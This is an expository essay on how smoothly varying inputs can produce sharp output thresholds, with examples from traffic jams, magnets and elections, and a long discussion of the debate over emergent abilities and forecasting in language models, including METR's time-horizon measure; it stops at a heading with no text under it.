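# How smoothly varying inputs can produce sharp output thresholds

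## What counts as a threshold

In ordinary use, a threshold is an input value at which an output that has barely changed starts to change a lot. For example, warming ice from a degree below its melting point to a degree above turns a surface that can bear a person's weight into water. Physicists, mathematicians, economists and machine-learning researchers all study curves like this. But the word "threshold" covers several shapes of curve, which need different explanations and allow different forecasts.

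Road traffic is an everyday example of a threshold. In December 2009, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues had students drive identical small cars around a 314-metre circular lane in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium, at a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour. They report in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013) that traffic ran smoothly with 25 cars or fewer, but jams formed with 28 or more, although the lane had no bottleneck. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped cars drifted backwards around the ring at about 20 kilometres an hour.

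### Jump, kink and steep smooth curve

The control parameter is the input that someone varies, here the density of cars. The order parameter is the output that distinguishes one regime from the other. Examples of order parameters in Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) include the density of a boiling fluid, the magnetisation of a magnet and the size of a connected cluster in a network.

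The control parameter is usually obvious, but a good order parameter may be hard to find. For traffic, the natural candidate is the number of cars that pass a fixed point each minute. This measure fails in the worst jams because a counter registers only moving cars. In two stadium sessions with stopped cars, the plot of flow against density looked much like the plot for free traffic. Tadaki and colleagues did not settle on an order parameter, but suggested the correlation between the cars' motions, which is almost absent in free flow. Tadaki (2016) took up that suggestion in *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows*, using the distribution and correlation of speeds.

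A jump is a discontinuity in the order parameter y as the control parameter x varies. y approaches one value as x approaches a critical value from below, and a different value as x approaches it from above. At the critical value, the system can show either. For example, when the external field on a magnet below its critical temperature changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the magnetisation reverses direction but keeps its size. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

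At a kink, y is continuous but has a discontinuous slope. With no external field, the same magnet has zero magnetisation above the critical temperature. As it cools below that temperature, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero, with a kink at the critical temperature. Physicists call this a continuous transition.

A steep smooth curve changes greatly over a short range of inputs, as the S-shaped logistic curve can. It has no breaks or corners, so fine enough measurements would show a gradual rise throughout.

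The transition width is the range of x over which y goes from 10% to 90% of its full change. A jump has width zero. A width is narrow or broad only relative to the location of the transition, so a width of 2 is narrow for a transition at x = 1,000 but broad for one at x = 3.

The table below gives y for three invented curves. The first jumps at 27.5. The second is zero up to 26, rises in a straight line and is flat from 30 onwards, with a kink at both points. The third is a logistic curve centred on 27.5.

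| x | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 35 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kink | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Steep smooth curve | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.2 |

Traffic researchers have not settled whether the transition to a jam is a jump or a kink. In the stadium, sessions with 28 to 30 cars showed both free and jammed flow at a given density, which suggests a jump, and Tadaki and colleagues concluded that the transition "seems to be first order". Computer models suggest a kink. In *Density Fluctuations and Phase Transition in the Nagel-Schreckenberg Traffic Flow Model*, which simulates cars that follow a few simple rules, the number of jammed cars grows linearly from zero at the transition. *Self-Organized Criticality and 1/f Noise in Traffic* also treats the jam on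 a ring as a continuous transition. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of output, since flow and the number of jammed cars are different quantities, and partly from the difference between the student drivers in the stadium and the simulated cars.

### Why the three shapes look alike in data

In the columns for 20, 25, 30 and 35, all three rows are 0, 0, 1, 1 to within 0.01. An experimenter who measured only at those four inputs, with an error of one percentage point, would have no reason to prefer one curve over another.

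The stadium sessions left a gap of this sort between 25 and 28 cars. The data were also noisy because the drivers' caution was in effect a second input that nobody controlled. On the first day the drivers were so cautious that fluctuations in speed did not grow with density, and the physicists excluded all of that day's sessions except the warm-ups from their main analysis.

Finer and more plentiful data can rule out more of the continuous curves that resemble a jump, but never all of them. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, prove this for a method economists often use to estimate the jump in an outcome at a cutoff, such as the test score that sends a pupil to summer school. Increasingly steep continuous curves can approximate any curve with a jump as closely as one likes, so for any finite sample some continuous curve would have produced almost the same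 data. The usual kind of test for the size of a jump is therefore no more likely to reject a false hypothesis than its worst-case rate of false alarms. A confidence interval with finite expected length has no guaranteed probability above zero of containing the true size.

The data alone cannot distinguish a jump from a steep smooth rise, so we also need to assume a limit on the slope, based on knowledge of the system. Suppose we know that y cannot change smoothly by more than 0.1 per unit of x. Then y can rise smoothly by at most 0.3 between x = 25 and x = 28, so a rise of 0.9 must include a jump, noise aside. Bertanha and Moreira found in simulations that the standard test still failed in finite samples even with such a limit.

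A system's finite size is a separate obstacle to a sharp threshold. Kadanoff sets out the argument that no finite system can have a true phase transition, using the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which every site of a lattice holds a spin that points up or down. Each arrangement c of the spins contributes a term exp(−H(c)/T) to a sum, where H(c) is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature. The magnet's thermodynamic properties follow from the logarithm of that sum. A finite lattice has finitely many arrangements, so the sum is positive and smooth. Its logarithm is therefore smooth too, and a break can occur only if the sum is infinite.

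Yet magnets do seem to flip. A small calculation reconciles the two facts. Take N spins so strongly coupled that they all point up or all point down, in a field of strength h (measured in units that absorb the temperature). There are only two arrangements, with weights e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), so the average magnetisation per spin is

m = (e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh).

This curve is smooth for every N, and its transition width is about 2.2/N. The change is gradual for one spin, but the width shrinks to about 0.022 for a hundred spins, and no instrument could resolve it for the roughly 10²³ atoms in a lump of iron. Real spins are less rigidly coupled, but Kadanoff describes the same steepening in numerical studies of larger and larger lattices.

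The threshold in an election also sharpens as the number of voters grows, but more slowly. Kalai and Safra's *Threshold Phenomena and Influences* considers n voters who each vote for Alice independently with probability p. Her chance of winning a simple majority rises from near 0 to near 1 around p = ½, over an interval whose length is proportional to 1/√n. A normal approximation puts the transition width at about 1.28/√n, which is 13 percentage points of support for a hundred voters and 0.13 of a point for a million.

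This is why so many results concern the limit of an infinitely large system, where the three shapes are distinct and a theorem can separate them. A finite system of the kind Kadanoff describes has only a steep smooth curve, and the useful question is whether that curve approaches a jump or a kink as the system grows. A result about the limit concerns a sequence of systems and does not necessarily give the threshold's width for any one of them. Kalai and Safra call explicit and realistic estimates an important goal, but warn that they may be difficult to obtain outside simple cases like majority voting.

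Whether physics needs the infinite limit is still disputed. *Less is Different* (2011) acknowledges that the standard argument for it is not a rigorous theorem. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) raises the possibility that the limit is merely useful, because it simplifies calculation and makes the type of transition easier to identify. The dispute changes little for someone with a measured curve, since the evidence to look for in either case is that the curve gets steeper as the system gets larger.

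### Sharp, sudden and unpredictable

People may call a change abrupt because it occurs over a small range of input, takes little time, or was unexpected. A change can have any one of these properties without the others.

The election with a million voters is sharp in its input, but if Alice's support rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, the transition takes about thirteen years, and everyone knows beforehand that it is centered on 50% support. A dimmer switch whose light is proportional to its setting has no sharp region, but turning it quickly brightens the room in an instant, as anyone would expect. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure gradually with dose and slowly over months, with the change centered on a dose that no doctor could have predicted.

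These properties are easy to confuse in language model training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from all stages of training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and ten random starting points for each size. On a task of continuing a repeated string, the probability a model gave the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Some small models never made the jump, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The jump was sudden, and its timing varied enough between runs to be hard to predict for any one of them, but larger models made it earlier on average.

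A plot against size can still look sharp in such a case. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that when runs tend either to succeed or to fail, a continuous shift in the odds of success can produce an apparent breakthrough. They also found that different random starting points can give either a smooth trend or an abrupt one.

The word "emergent" has added to the confusion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) splits the claim into sharpness and unpredictability and disputes both. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects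 that the scientific concept requires a new and simpler description of a system at a larger scale, not sharpness or unpredictability, and that such a description can arise without abrupt change.

### The questions to ask, in order

Judging a particular curve means answering up to five questions, starting with the easiest. A clear answer to an early question can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Does the steepness survive a change of axis? A logarithmic scale for the input, or a different way of scoring the output, can create steepness or remove it. A true jump survives any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of either axis.
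2. Does a smooth curve fit as well? If it does, the data give no reason to posit a break. In the stadium, the gap between 25 and 28 cars leaves room for both.
3. Does the width shrink with system size? Tadaki and colleagues varied the density on a ring of one circumference, so their sessions cannot answer this.
4. Does the output return by the same path? If jams formed at 28 cars as cars joined and cleared only at 24 as they left (invented figures), the ring would show hysteresis, which no single-valued curve can reproduce. Each stadium session held the number of cars fixed once all had entered, so this too remains open.
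5. Is there a mechanism, and has anyone measured it? In the standard account of jams, even flow becomes unstable above a critical density, and a small slowing grows as it passes back from driver to driver. Faster cars need longer gaps, so the critical density should fall as speed rises. It does: about 25 cars per kilometre on an expressway where free traffic runs at 120 kilometres an hour, against 80 to 90 in the stadium, where it ran at about 40.

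In AI, the answers affect whether anyone can forecast a capability from smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues repeat well-known scores on three-digit addition: 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A forecaster who trusted a smooth curve would have expected a large rise after the first two scores. A logistic curve in the logarithm of model size, drawn through those two scores, reaches about 99% at 175 billion, above the actual 80%. If the smallest model's true score was 3%, the same method gives about 74%. Three scores cannot rule out a jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but they give no reason to believe in one.

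Such a forecast needs a visible lower tail. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a test cannot register success rates much below one divided by its number of questions. A model that answers one question in 300 correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test, which leaves the forecaster nothing to extrapolate from. A jump has no lower tail, so a larger test would not help. Forecasting one requires understanding the mechanism well enough to know where the jump will occur, as with the election at one half.

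Schaeffer and colleagues describe a worry in AI safety that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, claimed in a heading about their work that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. That claim goes well beyond their results, which concern scores on particular tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that some of the reported jumps become smooth under continuous measures while others persist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

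## How the choice of axes changes the steepness of a curve

The forecasts for three-digit addition above used the logarithm of model size as input and the share of fully correct sums as output. The curve would have a different shape if the same scores were plotted against model size itself, or if sums with two of three digits correct earned partial credit, even though the models would be the same. It is therefore worth checking how much of a steep rise comes from the axes before looking for its cause.

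### The input axis

Plots of AI capability often have training compute on the horizontal axis. This is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. It varies over many factors of ten, so researchers usually plot its logarithm. Suppose a score y follows a logistic curve in x = ln C, where C is compute, with its midpoint at x0 = ln C0. Then exp(−k(x − x0)) equals (C0/C)^k, and

y = 1 / (1 + (C0/C)^k) = C^k / (C^k + C0^k).

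The score reaches 10% when (C/C0)^k is 1/9, and 90% when it is 9. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of 81^(1/k) for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in compute. The growth rates in the table are illustrative.

| Steepness k | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% | Years if compute triples yearly | Years if compute grows fivefold yearly |
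|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81x | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9x | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3x | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A rise that looks gradual on a logarithmic axis, where it spans nearly two factors of ten, can take less than three years.

A logarithmic compute axis alone can also produce an apparent threshold. Suppose a score is exactly proportional to compute and stands at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% when C is 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On a linear axis this is a straight line, but on a logarithmic axis it is almost flat for most of the plot and then rises steeply. The flat start of a logistic curve may also depend on the axis. With k = 1, the formula above is C/(C + C0), which has no flat start on a linear axis because its slope is greatest at zero compute and falls from there.

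Linear axes have the opposite fault: they exaggerate steepness when the inputs cover a wide range. With k = 2, the output rises from 10% to 90% as the input goes from C0/3 to 3C0. This rise fills about 16% of a logarithmic axis that runs from C0/1,000 to 1,000C0. On a linear axis with the same endpoints, it fills about 0.3% and looks vertical.

### The output axis

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task calls for a 20-token answer and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every token is right, the expected score is p^20.

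| Probability p that a token is right | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 19 percentage points from top to bottom, while exact-match accuracy rises by about 81 points, mostly at the end.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this calculation to model size. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. They assume, for illustration, that this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Writing it as (c/N)^a, with c and a positive, the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is roughly

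exp(−L(c/N)^a).

They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but find that the formula gives curves of the same general shape as the published ones.

Whether a longer answer makes the score rise more steeply depends on the horizontal axis. Under the formula, the score passes 10% when the loss summed over the answer is 2.30, and 90% when it is 0.105. The loss must therefore fall by a factor of about 22 between those points, and N must grow by a factor of 22^(1/a), however long the answer is. On an axis of log size, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape, which brings the flat foot of the curve into the range of models plotted. On an axis of p, the width of the rise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L.

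The steepness on that plot depends on a. If a is 1, the rise takes a 22-fold increase in size, and if a is 0.5, it takes an increase of about 480-fold. If a is 0.1, the factor is above ten trillion, a wider range of sizes than any family of models could cover. Exact-match scoring therefore explains a steep curve in log size only when the loss on the task itself falls fairly fast as size increases.

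It may do so for three-digit addition. The scores that Krakauer and colleagues list for the two smaller models imply that a is about 0.78. With that value, the formula predicts 72% for the largest model, which is closer to the actual score of 80% than the earlier logistic forecast of 99%. But if the smallest model's true score was 3%, the prediction drops to 43%, so the agreement could easily be luck.

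Pass-or-fail marking also steepens curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that reports the probability that a continuous score exceeds a fixed cutoff. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak compares this with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle climbs abruptly. Suppose, for illustration, that the average jump rises by 1 cm a week and individual jumps vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The success rate then goes from 10% to 90% in about 13 weeks. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, it would take less than three weeks, although the athlete would be improving no faster. Likewise, a test whose questions are all about equally hard gives a steeper curve than one whose questions vary in difficulty.

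### What a change of axis cannot remove

A curve's steepness, if finite, depends on the choice of axes. Any smooth curve y = f(x) with a positive slope everywhere, however steep, becomes a straight line when u = f(x) is the new input. This change of axis is smooth and strictly increasing, and it turns the curve into y = u, which has a slope of 1. Changing the output can also straighten a curve. For a logistic curve, the log odds ln(y/(1 − y)) equal k(x − x0), which is a straight line in x.

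Unlike steepness, a jump survives any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of either axis. If y jumps from A up to B at a critical value of x, applying such a function g to y changes the limits on the two sides to g(A) and g(B). Since g(A) is still less than g(B), the gap may look smaller but cannot close. Rescaling x in the same way only moves the critical value to another place on the axis.

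Rescaling the axes preserves hysteresis for the same reason. If the output at one value of x is y1 as x rises and y2 as x falls, then the rescaled outputs at the corresponding input are g(y1) and g(y2), which still differ. Rescaling also preserves a kink between two finite slopes, provided the rescaling is smooth and its slope is never zero, because it multiplies the slopes on both sides of the kink by the same positive number.

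These results require a continuous, strictly increasing rescaling, and pass-or-fail marking is neither continuous nor strictly increasing. With a cutoff of 0.5, it turns a smooth rise from 0.4 to 0.6 into a jump and hides a real jump from 0.2 to 0.4.

If a continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of a score gives a smooth curve, the original curve had no jump. But two scores for the same answers need not be rescalings of each other. For example, suppose ten answers of 20 tokens each contain ten wrong tokens in all, so the token error rate is 5%. The exact-match score is 0% if each answer has one wrong token, but 90% if all ten are in a single answer. A smooth curve for token error rate is therefore only indirect evidence about the curve for exact match.

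### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues based their claim about emergent abilities on other researchers' published scores. They plotted scores on eight tasks against training compute for five families of models, which received a few worked examples in the prompt. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

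Those two groups on MMLU are separated by a factor of at least 30. A logistic curve with k above about 1.3 could go from 10% to 90% of its full rise within that gap. The MMLU plot therefore shows that performance improved between the groups but gives little information about how abruptly it did.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the later criticism, warning that exact-match scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. They still thought that scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit is not an issue. The smoother loss also did not let them predict where the ordinary scores would rise.

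Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then tested the suspicion about scoring on the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The models improved abruptly on exact match when the answer had four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one must change to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

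For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied only on published results. At most five of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench uses showed possible emergence. In a separate list that another researcher had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the correct option has the highest probability. When the paper rescored LaMDA with the Brier score (the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer) on tasks where performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

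Their count of 39 metrics relied on an emergence score. This is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the typical step from one model to the next, where the typical step is the square root of the median squared step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives a counterexample of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical step is 10 and the score is 85/10 = 8.5. That is below the cutoff for emergence, although the last step looks like a jump. Another weakness is that the score depends on the order of the models but not on their sizes. It would be 8.5 whether the last model was twice as large as the third or a thousand times as large.

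Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create emergent abilities in vision tasks, where nobody had reported any. They trained image networks of several designs, including a shallow network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs, and chose metrics that would make performance appear to jump. They report that this worked on several tasks. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce an apparent threshold, but the arithmetic experiments are better evidence that it produced particular thresholds in language models.

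### Thresholds that remain on continuous scores

Perhaps the main challenge to the metric explanation came from changing the input axis. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss, which is the average loss on the text a model learns from. Models of different sizes fell on almost the same curve when plotted against loss, but mostly did not when plotted against compute.

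On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The threshold remained on MMLU and the Chinese exam when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score.

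Du and colleagues also dispute the Brier evidence about LaMDA. On a four-option exam where each option is correct equally often, a model that puts all its probability on the first option gets a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, but neither model's answers depend on the questions. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows that a model has become less overconfident, not that it can answer the questions. They think that only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for uniform guessing on the four tasks, although this rests on their guess about how the scores were normalised. The objection seems right to me in principle for any continuous score that can improve without knowledge of the answers.

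However, scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the curve has at most a kink, not a jump. Even the kink may not be real, because MMLU has 14,042 test questions, which gives a score near 25% a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A smooth curve that had risen by half a point before the apparent threshold would have looked flat.

Pretraining loss also has drawbacks as an input. Du and colleagues warn that its values are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different ways of dividing text into tokens. It also converts only roughly into model size. In the usual formula, the reducible loss, which is the part that training can still reduce, falls as a power of model size. If the exponent were 0.1 and the reducible loss at the threshold were 0.5, for example, an error of 0.02 in the loss would change the predicted size by about half.

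*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) retested the idea on models that learn to recall and continue sequences from their input. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly acquired a given ability at nearly the same loss. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly over 0.1. In one comparison, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, which is not negligible compared with those values.

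Other researchers try to rule out an artefact by measuring several outputs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks during training in several continuous quantities, including word length and vocabulary. This agreement makes it less likely that one odd metric is responsible. It is weaker evidence against an odd input axis, because compressing the input axis steepens every output curve at the same place and by the same factor. Zhao and colleagues found that scores for different random starting points stay in separate clusters on a continuous metric.

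### Smooth scores that do not predict

The three researchers who wrote the 2023 critique later helped find a limit to its remedy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely models' scores tracked their training compute at each stage of the accuracy calculation.

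The calculation starts with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a benchmark of science questions, this number had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log probability to a probability did not change the rank correlations, because this change of axis is strictly increasing. The next step divides by the total probability of the answer options, so the result also depends on the wrong answers. After this step, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. Measuring accuracy requires choosing the most probable option, which lowered the correlations again. Using the Brier score instead did little to restore them, because it is also calculated after the division.

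Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It picks the correct answer if the other three options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting how probability moves among the wrong answers on each question. These movements do not cancel out in a large test, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

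Barak makes a related point about tasks with many steps. A model may succeed only if it gets every step right, as with exact match, and nobody may know how to divide the task into steps until some model has solved it. Researchers can then construct a smooth measure that explains the rise, even though they didn't have it in time to predict the rise. He concludes that a smooth measure does not make every emergent ability a mirage.

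I think the metric explanation is largely right about why the curves are sharp in the arithmetic cases, but much weaker on whether the rise can be predicted. A smooth token score shows that exact match can rise sharply without an abrupt change inside the model. Someone who depends on the whole answer being correct still faces a steep curve and needs to know where it will rise.

### Replacing compute with a capability score

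Compute is a poor horizontal axis for comparing families of models because some families perform better than others with the same compute. Du and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA family, whose 13-billion-parameter model can score higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less compute. Plotting both families against compute would scatter the points even if each family followed a smooth curve.

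In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a capability score calculated from ordinary benchmarks. They looked for a few weighted averages of eight benchmark scores that would account for most of the differences among 77 models from 21 families. The first average explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family, the first average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

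Ruan and colleagues then modelled performance on harder tasks as a logistic function of these scores. Since the scores are linear in log compute within a family, each family's performance again follows the formula C^k/(C^k + C0^k), with its own k and C0. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shape on this axis, and that they could predict these abilities from models weaker than LLaMA-2 7B. One advantage of pooling many families is that it fills the gaps between points, since a single family often has only three to five models.

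Using a capability score as the input risks circularity, because the score consists of other test results. If every benchmark jumped at the same amount of compute, a plot of one against the others could still be smooth. The check against compute within each family guards against this, so anyone using a capability score should show that plot too.

Training data can distort either axis. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes one such distortion. If large or recent models were trained on more material resembling a test, a rise along the compute axis may partly reflect that exposure. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected a similar problem in INCITE, one of their five model families, whose results differed slightly from the rest. They speculated that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data.

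The wording of a question can also move a threshold far. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested facts in six formats at successive stages of training. The model became competent at completing a sentence after 70,000 training steps, at ordinary multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. A claim that the model acquired its knowledge at a particular step is therefore incomplete without the question format.

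### Choosing the axes

Analysts should fix the axes before they look at the results. With three possible inputs and four possible scores, an analyst has 12 plots to choose from. If each plot independently had a 10% chance of looking like a threshold by accident, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. Plots of the same models are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the analyst would still be tempted to choose a plot that looks like a threshold. Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted curves in advance and committed to checking them against future models, which also prevents an analyst from changing the axes later.

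The choice of axes should also be justified by how the result will be used. For a 20-digit account number, exact match is the right output measure because one wrong digit makes the answer useless. For a rough translation, credit for each correct part is closer to what the reader gets. A company deciding how much to spend on training needs compute on the input axis, whereas a government deciding when a rule must be ready needs dates. A steep curve on the axis that matters for a decision is a practical problem even if another axis would flatten it.

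An analyst should report at least two versions of the curve, changing one axis at a time so that the reader can see which axis is responsible for the steepness. For the account number, the analyst could plot exact match and average log probability per digit against log compute, then exact match against loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking whether the rise survives a change of prompt, a different slice of the data and an examination of the mechanism. If the rise is steep under exact match but smooth per digit, the analyst can test the prediction from p^L that shorter account numbers should reach any given score at a smaller model size.

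## Fitting a saturating curve before claiming a threshold

Once the axes are fixed, the next step is to check whether a smooth curve fits the data as well as a break does. The usual candidate is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe populations that grow until they run out of room.

### The logistic equation

Let x be the size of a population at time t, K the ceiling it approaches and k its growth rate while it is still tiny. Verhulst's equation is

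dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K).

The equation becomes easy to solve with the ratio r = x/(K − x), which compares what has grown with the room left. Differentiating r and substituting for dx/dt gives dr/dt = kr, so r grows exponentially at rate k and never slows. Writing t0 for the time when r = 1 gives r = exp(k(t − t0)), and therefore

x = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))).

At t0 the population is K/2. The curve is steepest there, with a slope of kK/4, because the product of x and the remaining room is greatest. r rises 81-fold between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, the same factor as in the compute example above. At rate k this takes ln(81)/k, so the transition width is 4.39/k. The early doubling time is 0.693/k, so the width is about 6.3 early doubling times whatever the ceiling. A quantity that initially doubled every seven months would take about 44 months to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

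The curve can therefore be steep in the middle without a threshold mechanism. The same equation holds before and after t0, and the growth rate per unit of x falls linearly from k to zero as x rises.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

The table shows an exponential that doubles at every step and two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100. The logistic curve with the higher ceiling has the same early growth rate as the exponential (k = 0.69), while the one with the lower ceiling has a slightly higher k of 0.76.

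| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 31.9 | 929 | 7,662 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 4.13 | 8.46 | 16.5 | 29.8 | 95 | 99.9 |

Up to t = 5, all three curves agree to within about 7%, so measurements with 10% errors could not distinguish them. By t = 15, the exponential is more than 300 times as high as the lower logistic curve.

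This happens because a logistic curve is nearly exponential when x is far below its ceiling, K. With the same starting value and k, it falls short of the exponential by a fraction of roughly x/K, which is only 1% when x is a hundredth of the ceiling. Refitting k makes even larger shortfalls hard to see, as in the bottom row. The ceiling becomes clear only after growth per unit of x has slowed considerably, and that rate has fallen by only half at the midpoint.

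### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces perhaps the best-known series to which people fit such curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

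p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long a model can work alone.

The horizon is the midpoint of a very gradual decline in predicted success. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), LessWrong user tdo gives METR's values for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81, so predicted success falls from 90% to 10% as tasks lengthen about 220-fold, from 9 minutes to 34 hours. But results on individual tasks were often all-or-nothing. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another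 third and had mixed results on the rest.

The assumed curve shape can also move the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths too. The 60% figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

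Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to replace the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and o1, whose horizons Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts at 4 and 40 minutes. Part of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from the time-horizon scale itself.

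### A sigmoid in release date

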